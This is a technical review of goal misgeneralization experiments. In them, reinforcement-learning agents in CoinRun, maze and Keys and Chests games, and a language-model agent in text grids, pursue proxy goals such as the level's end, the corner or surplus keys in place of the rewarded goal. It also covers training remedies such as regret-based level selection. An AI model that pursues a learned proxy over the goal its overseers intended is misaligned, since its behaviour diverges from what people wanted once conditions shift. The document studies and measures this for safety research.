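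The first 100 agents trained in mazes with textured backgrounds, whose colors are unevenly spread over the three grids. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected that this made the green grid more useful, which would explain why red and green lines gave such different results. When they trained 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds, most of the difference disappeared. Given a choice between a red line and a green line, these agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference, as expected if they used both grids.

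If the explanation is right, an agent that prefers the green line to the red one should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line. The two preferences were correlated, with an R² of 0.56, so the first accounts for a little over half of the variation in the second. This is decent support, but weaker than Ramanauskas and Şimşek expected. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, as if it had learned to seek the line shape and also favored green.

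Another result fits the explanation badly. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents on a red line against black, where only the red grid shows the target. They expected no misgeneralization because the agents had no choice of grid. But when these agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, which are equally bright in the red grid, about half went for each. If agents chose by shape whenever brightness was equal, nearly all of them should have taken the line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek say they can't explain this. The color grids are clearly part of the explanation, and the 2022 finding that agents go by color is too simple, but nobody has shown exactly what each of these agents detects.

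### One agent in 500

To look for rare behavior, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents on a white line against a black background. White appears in all three grids, so agents can learn the task in more ways. They tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects, with 1,000 levels per pair.

Only one of the 512 agents, named Agent-439 after its training seed, strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Two others had no preference for their own white line over a yellow one, apparently because they ignored the blue grid. Another did worse than random movement whenever both lines appeared in only one grid each. These agents differed from the rest only in their training seed.

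Ramanauskas and Şimşek found them by searching a large table of results, and such a search will always turn up something odd. Still, measurement noise can't explain a strong preference, because a percentage based on 1,000 levels has a standard error of at most 1.6 points. The frequency is much less certain. "One in 500" is a rough order of magnitude, because the 95 percent confidence interval for one case in 512 runs from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90.

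It is also unclear how often this would happen in the full-size game, where agents train for 20 times as many steps on much more varied mazes. Ramanauskas and Şimşek acknowledge that their simplified mazes may be too uniform for agents to learn anything very general.

### What a few training runs can show

Testing one agent on more levels does not reveal differences between agents. Suppose half of all training runs produce an agent that takes the gem 80 percent of the time, and the other half produce one that takes it 20 percent of the time. (These numbers are invented, but the green-line test did split the agents roughly this way.) An experimenter who trains one agent and tests it on 102 levels will get a figure near 80 or near 20 percent, with a standard error of about 4 points. Testing on ten thousand levels would shrink the error to 0.4 points, but the figure would still be about 30 points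 away from the average over training runs.

Training several agents helps, but slowly. If k agents all behave the same way, the largest share of training runs that could plausibly behave differently, at 95 percent confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/k)

For three agents this is 63 percent, and for ten it is 26 percent. An experimenter would need about 1,500 training runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one example of something that happens in one run in 500. At the original 30 to 40 GPU hours per run, nobody is going to do this with the full-size game.

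A single agent is enough to show that an agent *can* remain competent while pursuing the wrong goal, so the corner test shows this regardless of what other seeds would have produced. A claim about what such agents generally prefer needs many runs. Koch and colleagues concluded from their color test that the agent's inductive biases determine how its goal generalizes when the training reward is consistent with more than one goal. The later study suggests that these biases make some goals more likely than others, and that the seed can determine which one a particular agent learns.

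The preference for color doesn't carry over to every maze agent. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents in 8 × 8 mazes to reach objects in three colors and four shapes, then offered them pairs of other objects. Shape tended to matter more than color. Crosses were the most influential feature and black the least. They attribute this to a bias toward shape that earlier research had found in image-processing networks of this type. Their mazes were also drawn larger, at 16 × 16 pixels per square, so shapes were much easier to make out than in the original game. Size alone can't account for the difference, because the color grids still had a large effect in the simplified mazes of 2023, where each square was nearly 13 pixels wide. The two studies also used different networks, objects and training settings, any of which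 could have contributed.

Brown and Young trained each agent with a single seed, which they list as a limitation. They argue that the many combinations of colors and shapes partly make up for it. That is reasonable for the overall pattern, which rests on 12 agents trained on 12 different objects, but it doesn't show that any one agent's preferences would hold with another seed. The agent trained on red crosses, for example, might have chosen differently.

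## Keys and Chests: reversing the ratio of keys to chests

In Keys and Chests, the agent can't open a chest without a key, so it has to pursue the proxy goal of collecting keys to some extent even in the test levels. In CoinRun, by contrast, running to the end of the level gains the agent nothing once the coin has moved. The Keys and Chests agent goes wrong only by collecting keys for too long, which is harder to measure than a missed coin or a wrong turn in a maze.

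### The rules and the change in scarcity

Koch and colleagues kept Heist's maze and its display of held keys in the corner of the screen, but changed how the keys work. When the agent touches a key, the game adds it to an inventory, but the agent earns no reward. When the agent touches a chest while holding at least one key, the chest opens, the game removes one key from the inventory, and the agent earns a reward.

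The training levels have twice as many chests as keys, and the test levels have twice as many keys as chests. Koch and colleagues give only the ratio, so this example uses 3 keys and 6 chests in training and 6 keys and 3 chests in the test. Each opening uses up one key and one chest, so the agent can open at most min(K, C) chests in a level with K keys and C chests.

| | Training example | Test example |
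|---|---|---|
| Keys | 3 | 6 |
| Chests | 6 | 3 |
| Most chests the agent can open | 3 | 3 |
| Keys left over at best | 0 | 3 |
| Chests left over at best | 3 | 0 |

Another key is useful only if there is a chest left for it to open. If the agent has collected n keys so far, including those it has used, one more can help only when n is less than C. In the training example, n stays well below 6, so every key can open a chest. In the test example, the fourth key and any after it are useless.

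Collecting keys was never a perfect proxy, but every key in training was worth having, so an agent that takes every key would collect the same ones as an agent that takes only the keys it needs. The test levels separate these two agents by changing the number of keys, without moving the goal or adding a new kind of object. Koch and colleagues compare this kind of shift to the human appetite for high-calorie food, which was useful in the ancestral environment and now often leads to obesity.

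The new ratio also changes which object is hard to find. In training, chests are so common that the agent can concentrate on keys and expect to come across a chest soon afterward. An agent that has opened two chests and picked up its last key still has four chests to choose from in the training example, but only one in the test example. If each chest had a 20 percent chance of being within ten steps (an invented figure), the chance that at least one of the four was that close would be 59 percent, against 20 percent for the single chest. The agent has had much less practice finding distant chests than distant keys, so hesitation over the last chest isn't necessarily a sign that it prefers keys.

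### What the agent did

Koch and colleagues observed that the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the run trying to collect the keys in the inventory display, leaving one or more chests closed. They describe the agent's goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests.

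The paper describes these behaviors and illustrates them with pictures and videos, but it doesn't count how often the agent collected every key or how often it chased the display. The only measurement for this game is a curve of the agent's average return during training, which is much lower in levels with many keys than in levels with many chests.

The 2022 version of the paper adds a possible reason for the agent's behavior: keys turn up more often than rewards do, while still going together with reward in training. Since keys never pay, their frequency can't teach the agent anything by itself, but the critic could provide the link. Once the critic has learned that holding a key usually leads to reward, its estimate rises the moment the agent picks one up, and PPO then strengthens the actions that led to the key. The training settings make this more than a side effect. When PPO assigns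 credit for an action, it shrinks the contribution of later events by a factor of 0.95 per step on top of the ordinary discount. A chest that the agent opens 50 steps after picking up the key therefore contributes directly with a weight of only

(0.999 × 0.95)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.07

and most of the credit for picking up the key has to come through the critic. In effect, the actor may have trained as if keys paid. The group examined the critic only in CoinRun, so this remains a plausible mechanism that nobody has checked in this game.

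### What an unnecessary key costs

Suppose the agent already has all the keys it needs and spends 50 steps fetching another one before opening the last chest. At a discount of 0.999 per step, the delayed reward shrinks to

0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.951

of what it would have been, a loss of about 5 percent. If the agent has already opened the other two chests, that is less than 2 percent of what it can earn in the level. Even a detour that delays all three chests costs only 5 percent of the total. By the intended goal's own standard, collecting every key first is a small mistake, provided the agent opens the chests in the end.

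*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* remakes the game with two kinds of level, one with 3 keys and 10 chests and the other with 10 keys and 3 chests. It points out that a brief detour for a second key can be the best move if it lets the agent open later chests soon enough. Suppose an agent holding one key could open a chest at step 20, go back for a second key and open another chest at step 50. The two rewards would be worth 0.980 + 0.951 = 1.931. If it first spent four extra steps picking up the second key, it could open the chests at steps 24 and 26 and earn 0.976 + 0.974 = 1.950. A count of every key the agent took before opening a chest would include this second key as an error, so the count has to be limited to keys beyond the number of chests left to open.

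How a run ends also matters, but Koch and colleagues don't specify this. In the remake, a run ends when the agent has opened as many chests as the level allows. If the original game works the same way, the agent can't collect any more keys after opening the last chest, so an agent with even a slight preference for keys would do best to collect them first.

A small calculation shows how slight. Let the last chest be worth 1 to the agent and a surplus key be worth v. The agent stands at a junction with the chest 25 steps away in one direction and the key 25 steps away in the other. Going for the key first is better if

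v × 0.999²⁵ + 0.999⁷⁵ > 0.999²⁵

which simplifies to

v > 1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.049

An agent that valued chests 20 times as much as keys would therefore still collect the key before opening the last chest. Koch and colleagues write in the caption to their picture of the game that the agent values collecting keys more highly than opening chests, but the order in which it does the two can't establish that on its own. Leaving a chest closed for good, as the agent did when it chased the display, is better evidence of a strong pull toward keys, but it raises a different problem.

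### Why the return fell

The detours should reduce return only slightly, so the much lower return in the test levels is odd. Training curves usually show undiscounted reward. If this one does, detours don't lower it as long as the agent eventually reaches every chest, and the gap must come from chests that stayed closed or from a difference in the total reward available.

Occasional chasing of the display wouldn't explain the whole drop in return. If the agent did this in one run out of ten and missed one of three chests each time (these figures are also invented), its average return would fall by about 3 percent. Either it left chests closed more often than "occasionally" suggests, or something else also lowered its return.

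The time limit is one possible explanation. The remake allows 128 steps per run, so a 50-step detour uses nearly 40 percent of the time and can easily mean the agent opens one fewer chest. A short limit penalizes collecting unnecessary keys far more than the discount does.

The maximum return may also have differed between the training and test levels. In the example, it is three chests in both, but a two-to-one ratio doesn't guarantee this. If the training levels had 5 keys and 10 chests and the test levels had 6 keys and 3 chests, a perfect agent's return would fall from 5 to 3 without any misgeneralization. Raw returns are comparable only if the maximum is the same in both conditions.

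*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* deals with this by computing the maximum for each level separately. The program finds the shortest distance between every pair of objects. It then goes through the orders in which the agent could collect keys and open chests, given that it must hold a key to open each chest, and keeps the order with the highest discounted reward. For 6 keys and 3 chests, there are 120 ways to choose and order three keys, 6 ways to order the chests and 5 ways to interleave the two, which gives 3,600 possibilities. The remake has 21,600 because it has ten objects of one kind. An experimenter can then report how far the agent fell short of the best possible result in each level.

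Even a shortfall measured this way doesn't necessarily come from a preference for keys, because reversing the ratio can make the game harder for other reasons. In the remake, agents trained only on levels with many keys and few chests failed to earn high returns in levels with few keys and many chests. Too strong a preference for keys doesn't easily explain poor results where keys are scarce. A more likely explanation is that the agents had never had to work to find a key. The original agent may similarly never have had to work to find a chest.

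The remake therefore also tracks the average number of keys in the agent's inventory. Each level has only three chests, so an agent carrying more than three keys has probably collected too many. Agents that did badly in levels with many keys generally carried more of them, which fits the original description well. The measure also includes accidental pickups, because an agent automatically picks up any key it walks over and, in a maze with a single route to each place, can't avoid a key that lies between it and a chest. Counting only the keys for which the agent left the route to a chest would exclude these.

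### The keys in the corner of the screen

When the agent heads for the inventory display, it is heading for keys it already has. This looks like strong evidence that keys attract it, but the display is also unfamiliar. In the training example, the agent can hold at most three keys, and it usually holds only one if it opens chests as it goes. In the test example, it can hold six, so the corner can show a longer row of keys than the agent ever saw in training.

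The network also has no built-in way to distinguish a key in the display from a key in the maze. Its image-processing layers apply the same small filters across the whole picture, so anything that looks like a key can produce a similar response wherever it appears. The network could have learned to ignore one or two keys in the corner without learning to ignore five. It also has no memory, so it can't use the fact that it just picked those keys up.

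Chasing the display may therefore be a perceptual error. It still suggests something about what attracts the agent, because an agent that wanted only chests and already had enough keys would have no reason to go after another key, real or not. But a run that ends this way yields neither keys nor chests. The agent does badly at both the proxy and the intended goal, which makes this a capability failure by the usual definition.

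*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* provides some evidence that the excess collecting doesn't depend on this confusion. In its remake of the environment, agents see a stack of grids instead of a color picture. The keys in the maze are on one grid and the inventory is on another, so the two can't look alike. The agents still collected too many keys. However, holding more than three was just as unfamiliar to agents that had trained only with scarce keys, so the remake doesn't rule out unfamiliarity as a cause.

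### Levels that would separate the explanations

A simpler description of the original agent is that it collects all the keys and then opens all the chests. In training, this routine would open as many chests as any other and lose only a little reward to discounting. In the test, an agent following it would spend a long time collecting keys even if it didn't prefer keys to chests. Koch and colleagues describe the behavior slightly differently in two places. Their main text says the agent collected all the keys before opening the *last* chest, which suggests that it had opened others along the way rather than following a strict routine. Their picture caption says it collected all the keys before opening *any remaining* chests, which fits the routine better. Counting how often the agent collected keys and opened chests in each order would settle this, as would testing it on a few altered levels.

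| Alternative explanation | Altered level | Expected if the alternative is right | Expected if the agent pursues keys for their own sake |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full inventory display confuses the agent | Many keys, but the display never shows more than it did in training | The agent leaves surplus keys and opens the chests | It still makes detours for surplus keys |
| The agent collects all keys, then opens all chests | The agent holds two keys; one chest is 2 steps away, another is farther off, and a surplus key is 40 steps away | It passes up the nearby chest to get the key | It opens the nearby chest first, unless it values keys far more than chests |
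| The agent is bad at reaching a distant chest | One distant chest and a key in hand, with and without a surplus key elsewhere | It struggles in both versions | It goes straight to the chest when there is no other key and makes a detour when there is |

Limiting the display is better than blanking it out, because an agent without memory needs the display to know that it has a key. The second chest in the middle row prevents the first opening from ending the run. If an agent weighs value against distance, the point at which it switches from the key to the chest roughly measures how much it values each. When both distances are short compared with the discount horizon of about 1,000 steps, an agent that values a key twice as much as a chest should go for the chest first once the key is more than about twice as far away. An agent following a fixed routine wouldn't switch at any distance.

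Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, used similar controls with a language model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which moved through small grids presented as text. In one set of grids, the model needed a key to open a door on the way to its destination, and it always got there. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still reached the destination in 98.9 percent of 100 runs, but it picked up the key in 17 percent of them, and 75 percent of its wasted moves were toward the key. The success rate alone would have shown almost none of this effect.

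In another test, the grid had two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it, and the model picked up the key in 67.3 percent of runs. Arghal and colleagues also ran the same grid without the key, which is the right comparison, but they don't report how often the model took that route in those runs. It may have favored that side anyway. The model reached the destination in 71.4 percent of runs with the key and 75.5 percent without it. With about 100 runs of each kind, the difference has a standard error of roughly 6 points and could easily be chance.

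The language model had never trained on levels where keys were scarce, and its instructions explained what a key was, so its behavior isn't evidence about the Procgen agent. But the two-route design would also work for that agent. The game's mazes have no loops, so the experimenter would have to remove a wall to create two equally long routes to the last chest, then put a surplus key on one of them. Taking the key would add no distance. To measure how much farther the agent would travel for a key, the experimenter could lengthen the route with the key a few squares at a time until the agent stopped choosing it.

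## Varying how much the goal moves during training

Each experiment so far trained agents in one way and tested them on one changed set of levels. In a graded series, the experimenter trains several agents, moving the goal more during training for each successive agent, and tests them all on the same kind of level. If the agents trained with more goal movement miss the goal less often, the improvement can't be due to easier test levels.

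The agents can still differ in skill as well as goals. An agent that trained with some coins on ledges has practiced jumping onto ledges and may miss fewer coins for that reason alone. Training runs also differ by chance, although chance is less likely to produce a steady trend across five agents than a difference between two.

### How often the coin moves

Koch and colleagues trained CoinRun agents with the coin placed randomly 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10 percent of the time, then tested each agent with the coin always placed randomly. The more often the coin was placed randomly in training, the less often the agent ran to the end of the level without it. Agents trained at 2 percent did this about a third as often as agents trained at 0 percent.

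That is a large effect for a small change in what training rewards. Suppose an agent that ignores the coin still gets half of the moved coins by accident. With random coins in 2 percent of the levels, it loses only

0.02 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.01

or 1 percent of the reward it could have earned. One possible reason why this was enough is that missed coins supply more than their share of the training data. PPO collects a fixed number of steps, not a fixed number of runs, and a run in which the agent misses the coin can last for the full 1,000 steps. If all other runs take 200 steps on average, the 1 percent of runs with a missed coin supply

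(0.01 × 1,000) / (0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 200) ≈ 0.048

or nearly 5 percent of the steps. Moved coins may also matter more early in training. A beginner that can't yet survive a whole level can still reach a coin near the start, so moved coins may supply more than their share of its first rewards.

### Which levels the failures come from

The same graph shows that capability failures became more frequent as the coin moved more often in training. The interpretation of this increase depends on whether the group counted the failures on training or test levels, and the two versions of the paper differ on this. In the 2021 version, both frequencies follow a description of testing the agents with randomly placed coins, so both seem to come from the test levels. According to the 2022 version, the misses come from the test levels and the capability failures from the training levels.

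Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent trained without random coins has a miss rate of 45 percent and a capability failure rate of 5 percent, and an agent trained with 10 percent random coins has rates of 10 and 15 percent. If both rates were measured on the test levels, the first agent gets the coin in 50 percent of them and the second in 75 percent. The miss rate fell by 35 points, and the extra capability failures could explain at most 10 of those. If the capability failures were measured on the training levels, the agents' success rates on the test levels can't be calculated. The second agent might get the coin in 90 percent of the test levels, or it might die early in most of them, which would also keep its miss rate low.

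The likely reason for the rise changes too. On test levels, an agent that goes after moved coins attempts jumps that an agent running past them avoids. An agent that has seen only a few moved coins may also have learned that running right isn't always enough, without learning what to do instead. These explanations don't go far on training levels, because about 90 percent or more of those are stock levels. If the second agent in the example still failed in only 5 percent of its stock levels, then even failing in every level with a random coin would bring its total to

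0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.145

or 14.5 percent, which is short of 15. It would have to be playing the ordinary game worse as well, whether because of the moved coins or by chance.

Each agent's training levels contain a different share of random coins, so counting failures on those levels also gives up the main advantage of a graded series, which is that agents can be compared under the same conditions. The count does show whether each agent learned to play the levels it trained on. Showing that the agents kept their skills when the coin moved would have required reporting all three outcomes (coin, miss and capability failure) on the same test levels.

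### How far the goal moves

The CoinRun series varied how often the coin moved, and when it moved, it could be anywhere. In the Maze series, the cheese was placed at random within a region around the corner, and the size of that region varied. According to the 2022 version of the paper by Koch and colleagues, location remained a proxy for the goal until the region was quite large.

The caption to the 2022 graph gives region sizes from 1 to 16, but the 15 agents that Mini and colleagues examined had sizes from 1 to 15. Either the caption is off by one or they didn't have the last agent, but this doesn't affect the result. They fitted a statistical model to the behavior of each agent from size 3 to size 15, using about 550 mazes per agent. All 13 agents were less likely to go to the cheese the farther it was from the top-right corner, even with two other distances held fixed. This wouldn't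 be expected of agents that pursued only the cheese, so they seem to have kept some tendency to head for the corner, even at 15 × 15.

A region's size means different things in different mazes. Procgen's mazes come in 12 odd widths from 3 to 25, and a 5 × 5 region covers all of a small maze but only a little of a large one:

| Corner region | Maze sizes it covers completely | Share of the largest maze |
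|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 0 of 12 | 0.2% |
| 5 × 5 | 2 of 12 | 4% |
| 10 × 10 | 4 of 12 | 16% |
| 15 × 15 | 7 of 12 | 36% |

For the agent with the 5 × 5 region, the cheese could therefore be anywhere in the maze about a sixth of the time during training, but only in mazes so small that it was never far away. Even the agent with the 15 × 15 region never trained with cheese in the lower left of a full-size maze.

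Widening the region also places the cheese away from the exact corner more often, and much of that increase comes in the first step, from 1 × 1 to 2 × 2. The cheese is always in the corner with a 1 × 1 region. A 2 × 2 corner block has only two or three open squares, because the square diagonally next to the corner is always a wall, so the cheese is away from the corner in half to two-thirds of the levels. Yet the agent trained with the 2 × 2 region, as described earlier, still didn't pursue distant cheese. In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2 percent of levels had a much larger effect.

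The layout of the maze may explain this. If the cheese is next to the corner, it is either on the mouse's route to the corner or one square beyond it, because a maze without loops has only one route to each square. A mouse can go to the corner, continue for one square if necessary, and do as well as a mouse that looks for cheese, so training hardly penalizes ignoring the goal even though it moves often.

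In their version of CoinRun, Shah and colleagues widened the range of coin positions during training, starting from the right-hand end of the level. When the range covers the last 20 percent, their program puts the coin at 80, 90 or 100 percent of the level's length with equal probability, so the coin is away from the end in two-thirds of the levels but never far from it. Agents trained this way later collected coins placed anywhere in the level.

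An agent that runs past a coin 80 percent of the way through the level gets no reward unless it turns back, so training encourages it to learn about coins. It can learn to run right until a coin appears and then go and get it, which works just as well when the coin is 30 percent of the way through. A maze agent that searches only near the corner has had no such practice in leaving its route early.

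Shah and colleagues measured average reward, which doesn't distinguish missing the coin from dying. Videos on their companion website help tell the two apart. The agent trained with the coin only at the end keeps dodging monsters and obstacles, reaches the end and runs out of time with no reward. The agent trained on the last 20 percent dodges just as well and gets the coin. The site has both randomly selected and handpicked videos, so viewers can check whether the handpicked ones are typical.

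### Distinguishing levels

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* defines more exactly what a training set needs more of. A distinguishing level is one on which pursuing the proxy scores worse on the intended goal than pursuing the intended goal does. For the formal version, let V(π, θ) be the discounted reward that policy π can expect from the intended goal in level θ. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal. It is C-distinguishing if at least one policy π that is best for the proxy satisfies

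max V(·, θ) − V(π, θ) > C

where the maximum is over all policies. Suppose the cheese is 20 steps away and worth 1 point. The best policy earns 0.999¹⁹ ≈ 0.981, because the first step isn't discounted. A mouse that goes to an empty corner and stays there earns 0. The level is therefore C-distinguishing for any C below 0.981.

Because the definition uses the words "at least one", it counts a level as distinguishing even when the cheese blocks the only way to the corner. Touching the cheese ends the run, so the mouse can never reach the corner in such a level. Every policy therefore scores zero on the proxy and ties for best, including policies that avoid the cheese. But a mouse that heads for the corner would run into the cheese and get full reward, so the paper's full term, "possibly proxy-distinguishing", is more accurate.

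To vary the share of such levels precisely, the researchers used three small maze games: the remakes of Maze and of Keys and Chests described earlier, and Cheese on a Dish. Each has a 13 × 13 grid. Every square has a 25 percent chance of being a wall, except any square reserved for the cheese. The program places the mouse and the other objects on open squares.

| Game | Levels where the goals agree | Levels that separate them |
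|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top-left corner | Cheese on a random open square |
| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish on the same square | Cheese and dish placed independently |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys and 10 chests | 10 keys and 3 chests |

Cheese on a Dish adapts the original test of color against shape. The agent is rewarded for reaching the cheese, the dish is the proxy, and touching either one ends the run. The agent's input shows the dish on six grids and the cheese on only one, which makes the dish more prominent.

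For each game, the researchers mixed training levels from two generators. A share α of the levels came from the generator that separates the goals, and the rest came from the other. They varied α from 0.001 to 10 percent and included 0 and 100 percent for comparison. The test levels always came from the generator that separates the goals.

### Why rare levels may not be enough

If the reward in each level lies between 0 and 1, an agent that always pursues the proxy loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 point on each distinguishing one. Its average on the training levels is therefore at most α below the best possible. Training never finds the exact best policy, so suppose it stops within ε of the best average. If α ≤ ε, it may stop at an agent that always pursues the proxy. Misgeneralization is therefore possible under these conditions, but we can't conclude from this that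 it will happen.

The proposed remedy is to choose training levels by regret, the gap between the best possible score on a level and the agent's score. An agent that pursues the proxy has little regret on levels where the proxy and the intended goal agree, and a lot where they conflict. Training on high-regret levels should therefore repeat the rare levels where the goals conflict until the agent handles them. The paper proves that an agent within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret is also within ε of the best score on the test levels, however rare those conflicts were in the original mix. The proof assumes the method can find the highest-regret levels.

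The experiments compared a standard method with two that use regret:

- Domain randomization, the standard method, draws fresh levels from the fixed mix.
- Robust prioritized level replay keeps 4,096 levels with high estimated regret and trains the agent only on these.
- ACCEL also makes altered copies of levels it has used, with 12 random edits each. In the main experiments, an edit could add or remove a wall, move the mouse, or in Keys and Chests move a single key or chest. It couldn't move the cheese or the dish, or change the number of keys or chests.

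Both regret-based methods require the best possible score on a level. The researchers tried estimating it as the highest score any version of the agent had achieved on that level, and also tried using the exact maximum, which their program calculated from the layout.

### How many distinguishing levels each method needed

| Method | Where agents pursued the intended goal |
|---|---|
| Domain randomization | From about 10% distinguishing levels in Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests, and from about 1% in Cheese on a Dish |
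| Level replay, estimated or exact maximum | At 1% in Cheese in the Corner |
| ACCEL, estimated maximum | At 1% in Cheese in the Corner, but worse than domain randomization in Keys and Chests |
| ACCEL, exact maximum | At every share tested above zero, down to 0.001%, in all three games |

Agents trained by domain randomization with fewer levels that distinguished the intended goal from the proxy did well on levels where the two goals agreed. When the goals differed, these agents often reached the proxy, so a general lack of skill doesn't explain their low scores.

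Some of these percentages correspond to very few distinguishing levels. In the two cheese games, training ran for 200 million steps in rounds of 32,768 steps, or about 6,100 rounds. With 256 fresh levels per round, domain randomization went through about 1.56 million levels. A 10 percent share is about 156,000 distinguishing levels, and a 0.001 percent share is about 16. ACCEL drew about as many fresh levels, because it alternated between drawing new ones and training on stored ones. By this arithmetic, it needed only about 16 original distinguishing levels, which it could then copy and alter many times.

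ACCEL did badly in Keys and Chests when it used the estimated maximum, because an agent rarely finds all three chests by luck. If the agent has never done well on a level, its highest score so far is low, so the estimated regret is low too. ACCEL then neglects the levels on which the agent has most to learn.

Choosing levels by low score alone works even worse. When the researchers tried this in Cheese in the Corner, walls cut the mouse off from the cheese in about 80 percent of the stored levels at most values of α, compared with about 18 percent of levels from the generator that puts the cheese in the corner. A low score can mean that a level is impossible, but the exact regret on such a level is zero.

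### Why the thresholds differ

Domain randomization needed about 10 percent in Cheese in the Corner, while 2 percent made a large difference in CoinRun. The paper says 2 percent prevented goal misgeneralization in CoinRun, which is a little strong, since some misses remained. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the games differ and the newer study used a learning rate one-tenth as large. In the cheese games, its bonus for keeping actions varied was also one-tenth as large. An agent that acts less randomly is less likely to come across cheese away from its usual route, so it may need more levels to learn from.

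Two further experiments with Cheese on a Dish show how much the threshold depends on such choices. In one, the training levels stayed the same but the dish appeared on one grid instead of six, so the proxy no longer stood out. All the methods were then fairly robust even with very few distinguishing levels. The other experiment used longer training. When 0.1 percent of levels were distinguishing, domain randomization gradually stopped misgeneralizing after 200 million steps. At lower shares, it still did not perform as well after 1.5 billion steps as most of the regret-based methods had after 200 million.

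They also varied how far the cheese moved, as the original Maze series had done, by restricting the cheese in distinguishing levels to corner regions of different sizes. Domain randomization scored low with every region size they tried. Some of the regret-based methods learned to find cheese anywhere in the maze, which again suggests that small moves can be enough if the agent sees them often and loses reward by ignoring them.

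An average score doesn't show where an agent fails, so the researchers also tested agents from Cheese in the Corner on 122 levels with the same walls and starting square, moving only the cheese. As α rose, the agents generally reached the cheese in more positions, but some still failed at certain positions. These results cover a single layout and one training seed per setting, so those failures may be peculiar to the agents tested.

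### Labels that are only approximately right

Setting α, the share of distinguishing levels in the original mix, to 0 keeps these levels out of training only if nothing else in the training method can move the goal. In another version of ACCEL, the edits could put the cheese on any open square or switch the numbers of keys and chests. This version learned the intended goal even at α = 0 because it made its own distinguishing levels. Since a regret-based method can train the agent on a very different mix from the original, the researchers also recorded the share of distinguishing levels that each method selected.

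To count them, they used a shortcut. In Cheese in the Corner, they counted every level with the cheese outside the corner as distinguishing. Some of these have walls all around the cheese or the mouse, so every policy scores zero and the level teaches nothing. This affects about 7 percent of the levels with randomly placed cheese. A nominal share of 10 percent is then really about

0.10 × 0.93 = 0.093

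or 9.3 percent of all levels. But 18 percent of the levels with the cheese in the corner are impossible too, so distinguishing levels make up about 11 percent of those in which the agent can earn anything. Either way, the error is small compared with the tenfold steps between the shares.

The shortcut is rougher in Keys and Chests. The researchers acknowledge that they classified these levels by the total number of keys and chests, without checking which ones the mouse could reach or how they were laid out. If walls cut off each of the 13 objects independently 7 percent of the time, all of them would be within reach in only

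0.93¹³ ≈ 0.39

or 39 percent of levels. The true figure is probably higher, because walls around the mouse cut it off from everything at once. Many of the errors also won't matter. With nine keys in reach instead of ten, the mouse can still waste time on useless keys. If all the keys lie on the shortest route past the chests, however, collecting every one costs nothing, and the level doesn't penalize the proxy at all.

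Errors in the other direction matter more when α is zero. In a level with 3 keys and 10 chests, walls may leave only one chest within reach, so two of the keys are useless and an agent that collects them first loses a little reward. Agents that were supposed to train on no distinguishing levels may therefore have seen some. The researchers' program already treats unreachable objects as infinitely far away when it calculates the exact maximum, so the researchers could have used the same distances to count only the keys and chests within reach.

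## What predicts whether the maze agent goes to the cheese

The agent in the original corner test was trained with the cheese always in one square, and it ignored cheese anywhere else. An agent trained with the cheese anywhere in the top-right 5 × 5 squares goes to distant cheese in some mazes and passes it by in others. Mini and colleagues show one maze in which it came within three squares of the cheese and then carried on to the corner. They studied this agent closely and tried to predict from the layout of the maze whether it would go to the cheese.

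### Which mazes they kept

Mini and colleagues drew 10,000 level seeds at random from the first million, ran the agent once in each maze and recorded whether it reached the cheese. They discarded mazes without a decision square, because the agent never has to choose there, and mazes with cheese in the top-right 5 × 5 squares, where the agent had found it in training. That left 5,239 mazes.

Peli Grietzer, who did the statistics, described the screening slightly differently in *Behavioural statistics for a maze-solving agent* (2023), a forum post published before the paper. The post mentions only the first rule but gives the same count of 5,239. The two descriptions can't both be complete, since the second rule must have removed some mazes. The post probably omits the second rule, because its success rate and accuracies also match the paper's.

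The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of the kept mazes (about 3,740). An agent that went straight to the corner and stayed there would have reached it in none of them, because the cheese in these mazes is never on the way. So this agent does not ignore the cheese, although that is a fair description of the agent trained with cheese in the exact corner.

The screening also makes the agent look worse than it would on ordinary levels. If it always got the cheese in the 4,761 discarded mazes, its success rate over all 10,000 would be

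(5,239 × 0.714 + 4,761 × 1) / 10,000 ≈ 0.85

or about 85 percent. That is the highest rate the data allow. The assumption is reasonable for cheese in the corner region, where a later plot by Mini and colleagues shows perfect performance. It's less certain for cheese on the way to the corner, because the mouse sometimes settles somewhere short of it.

For each maze, the regression uses only whether the mouse reached the cheese. The 28.6 percent of runs where it didn't therefore include some where it went to the corner and some where it reached neither place. Brown and Young avoided this problem in their own maze study by counting runs that reached neither object as a separate outcome. The successes may also include runs where the mouse went toward the corner first and came across the cheese later.

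### Predicting the outcome from distances

Grietzer measured distance both in steps (legal moves through the maze) and in a straight line, ignoring walls. He did this for five pairs of places, such as the cheese and the decision square, which gave ten distances. An eleventh measurement was the cheese's distance from the bottom left of the game's 25 × 25 grid.

He then used logistic regression, a standard way of predicting a yes-or-no outcome. It multiplies each measurement by a weight, adds the results to a constant and converts the total, z, into a probability:

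p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A total of zero means a predicted 50 percent chance that the mouse reaches the cheese. A positive total means a higher chance, and a negative total means a lower one. The program chooses the weights that best fit the recorded outcomes. A negative weight on a distance means that the mouse is less likely to reach the cheese when that distance is larger and the other measurements stay the same. This version also penalizes large weights, which pushes the weights of unhelpful measurements toward zero. For each of many random splits, the program fitted the weights on 80 percent of the mazes and tested them on the other 20 percent.

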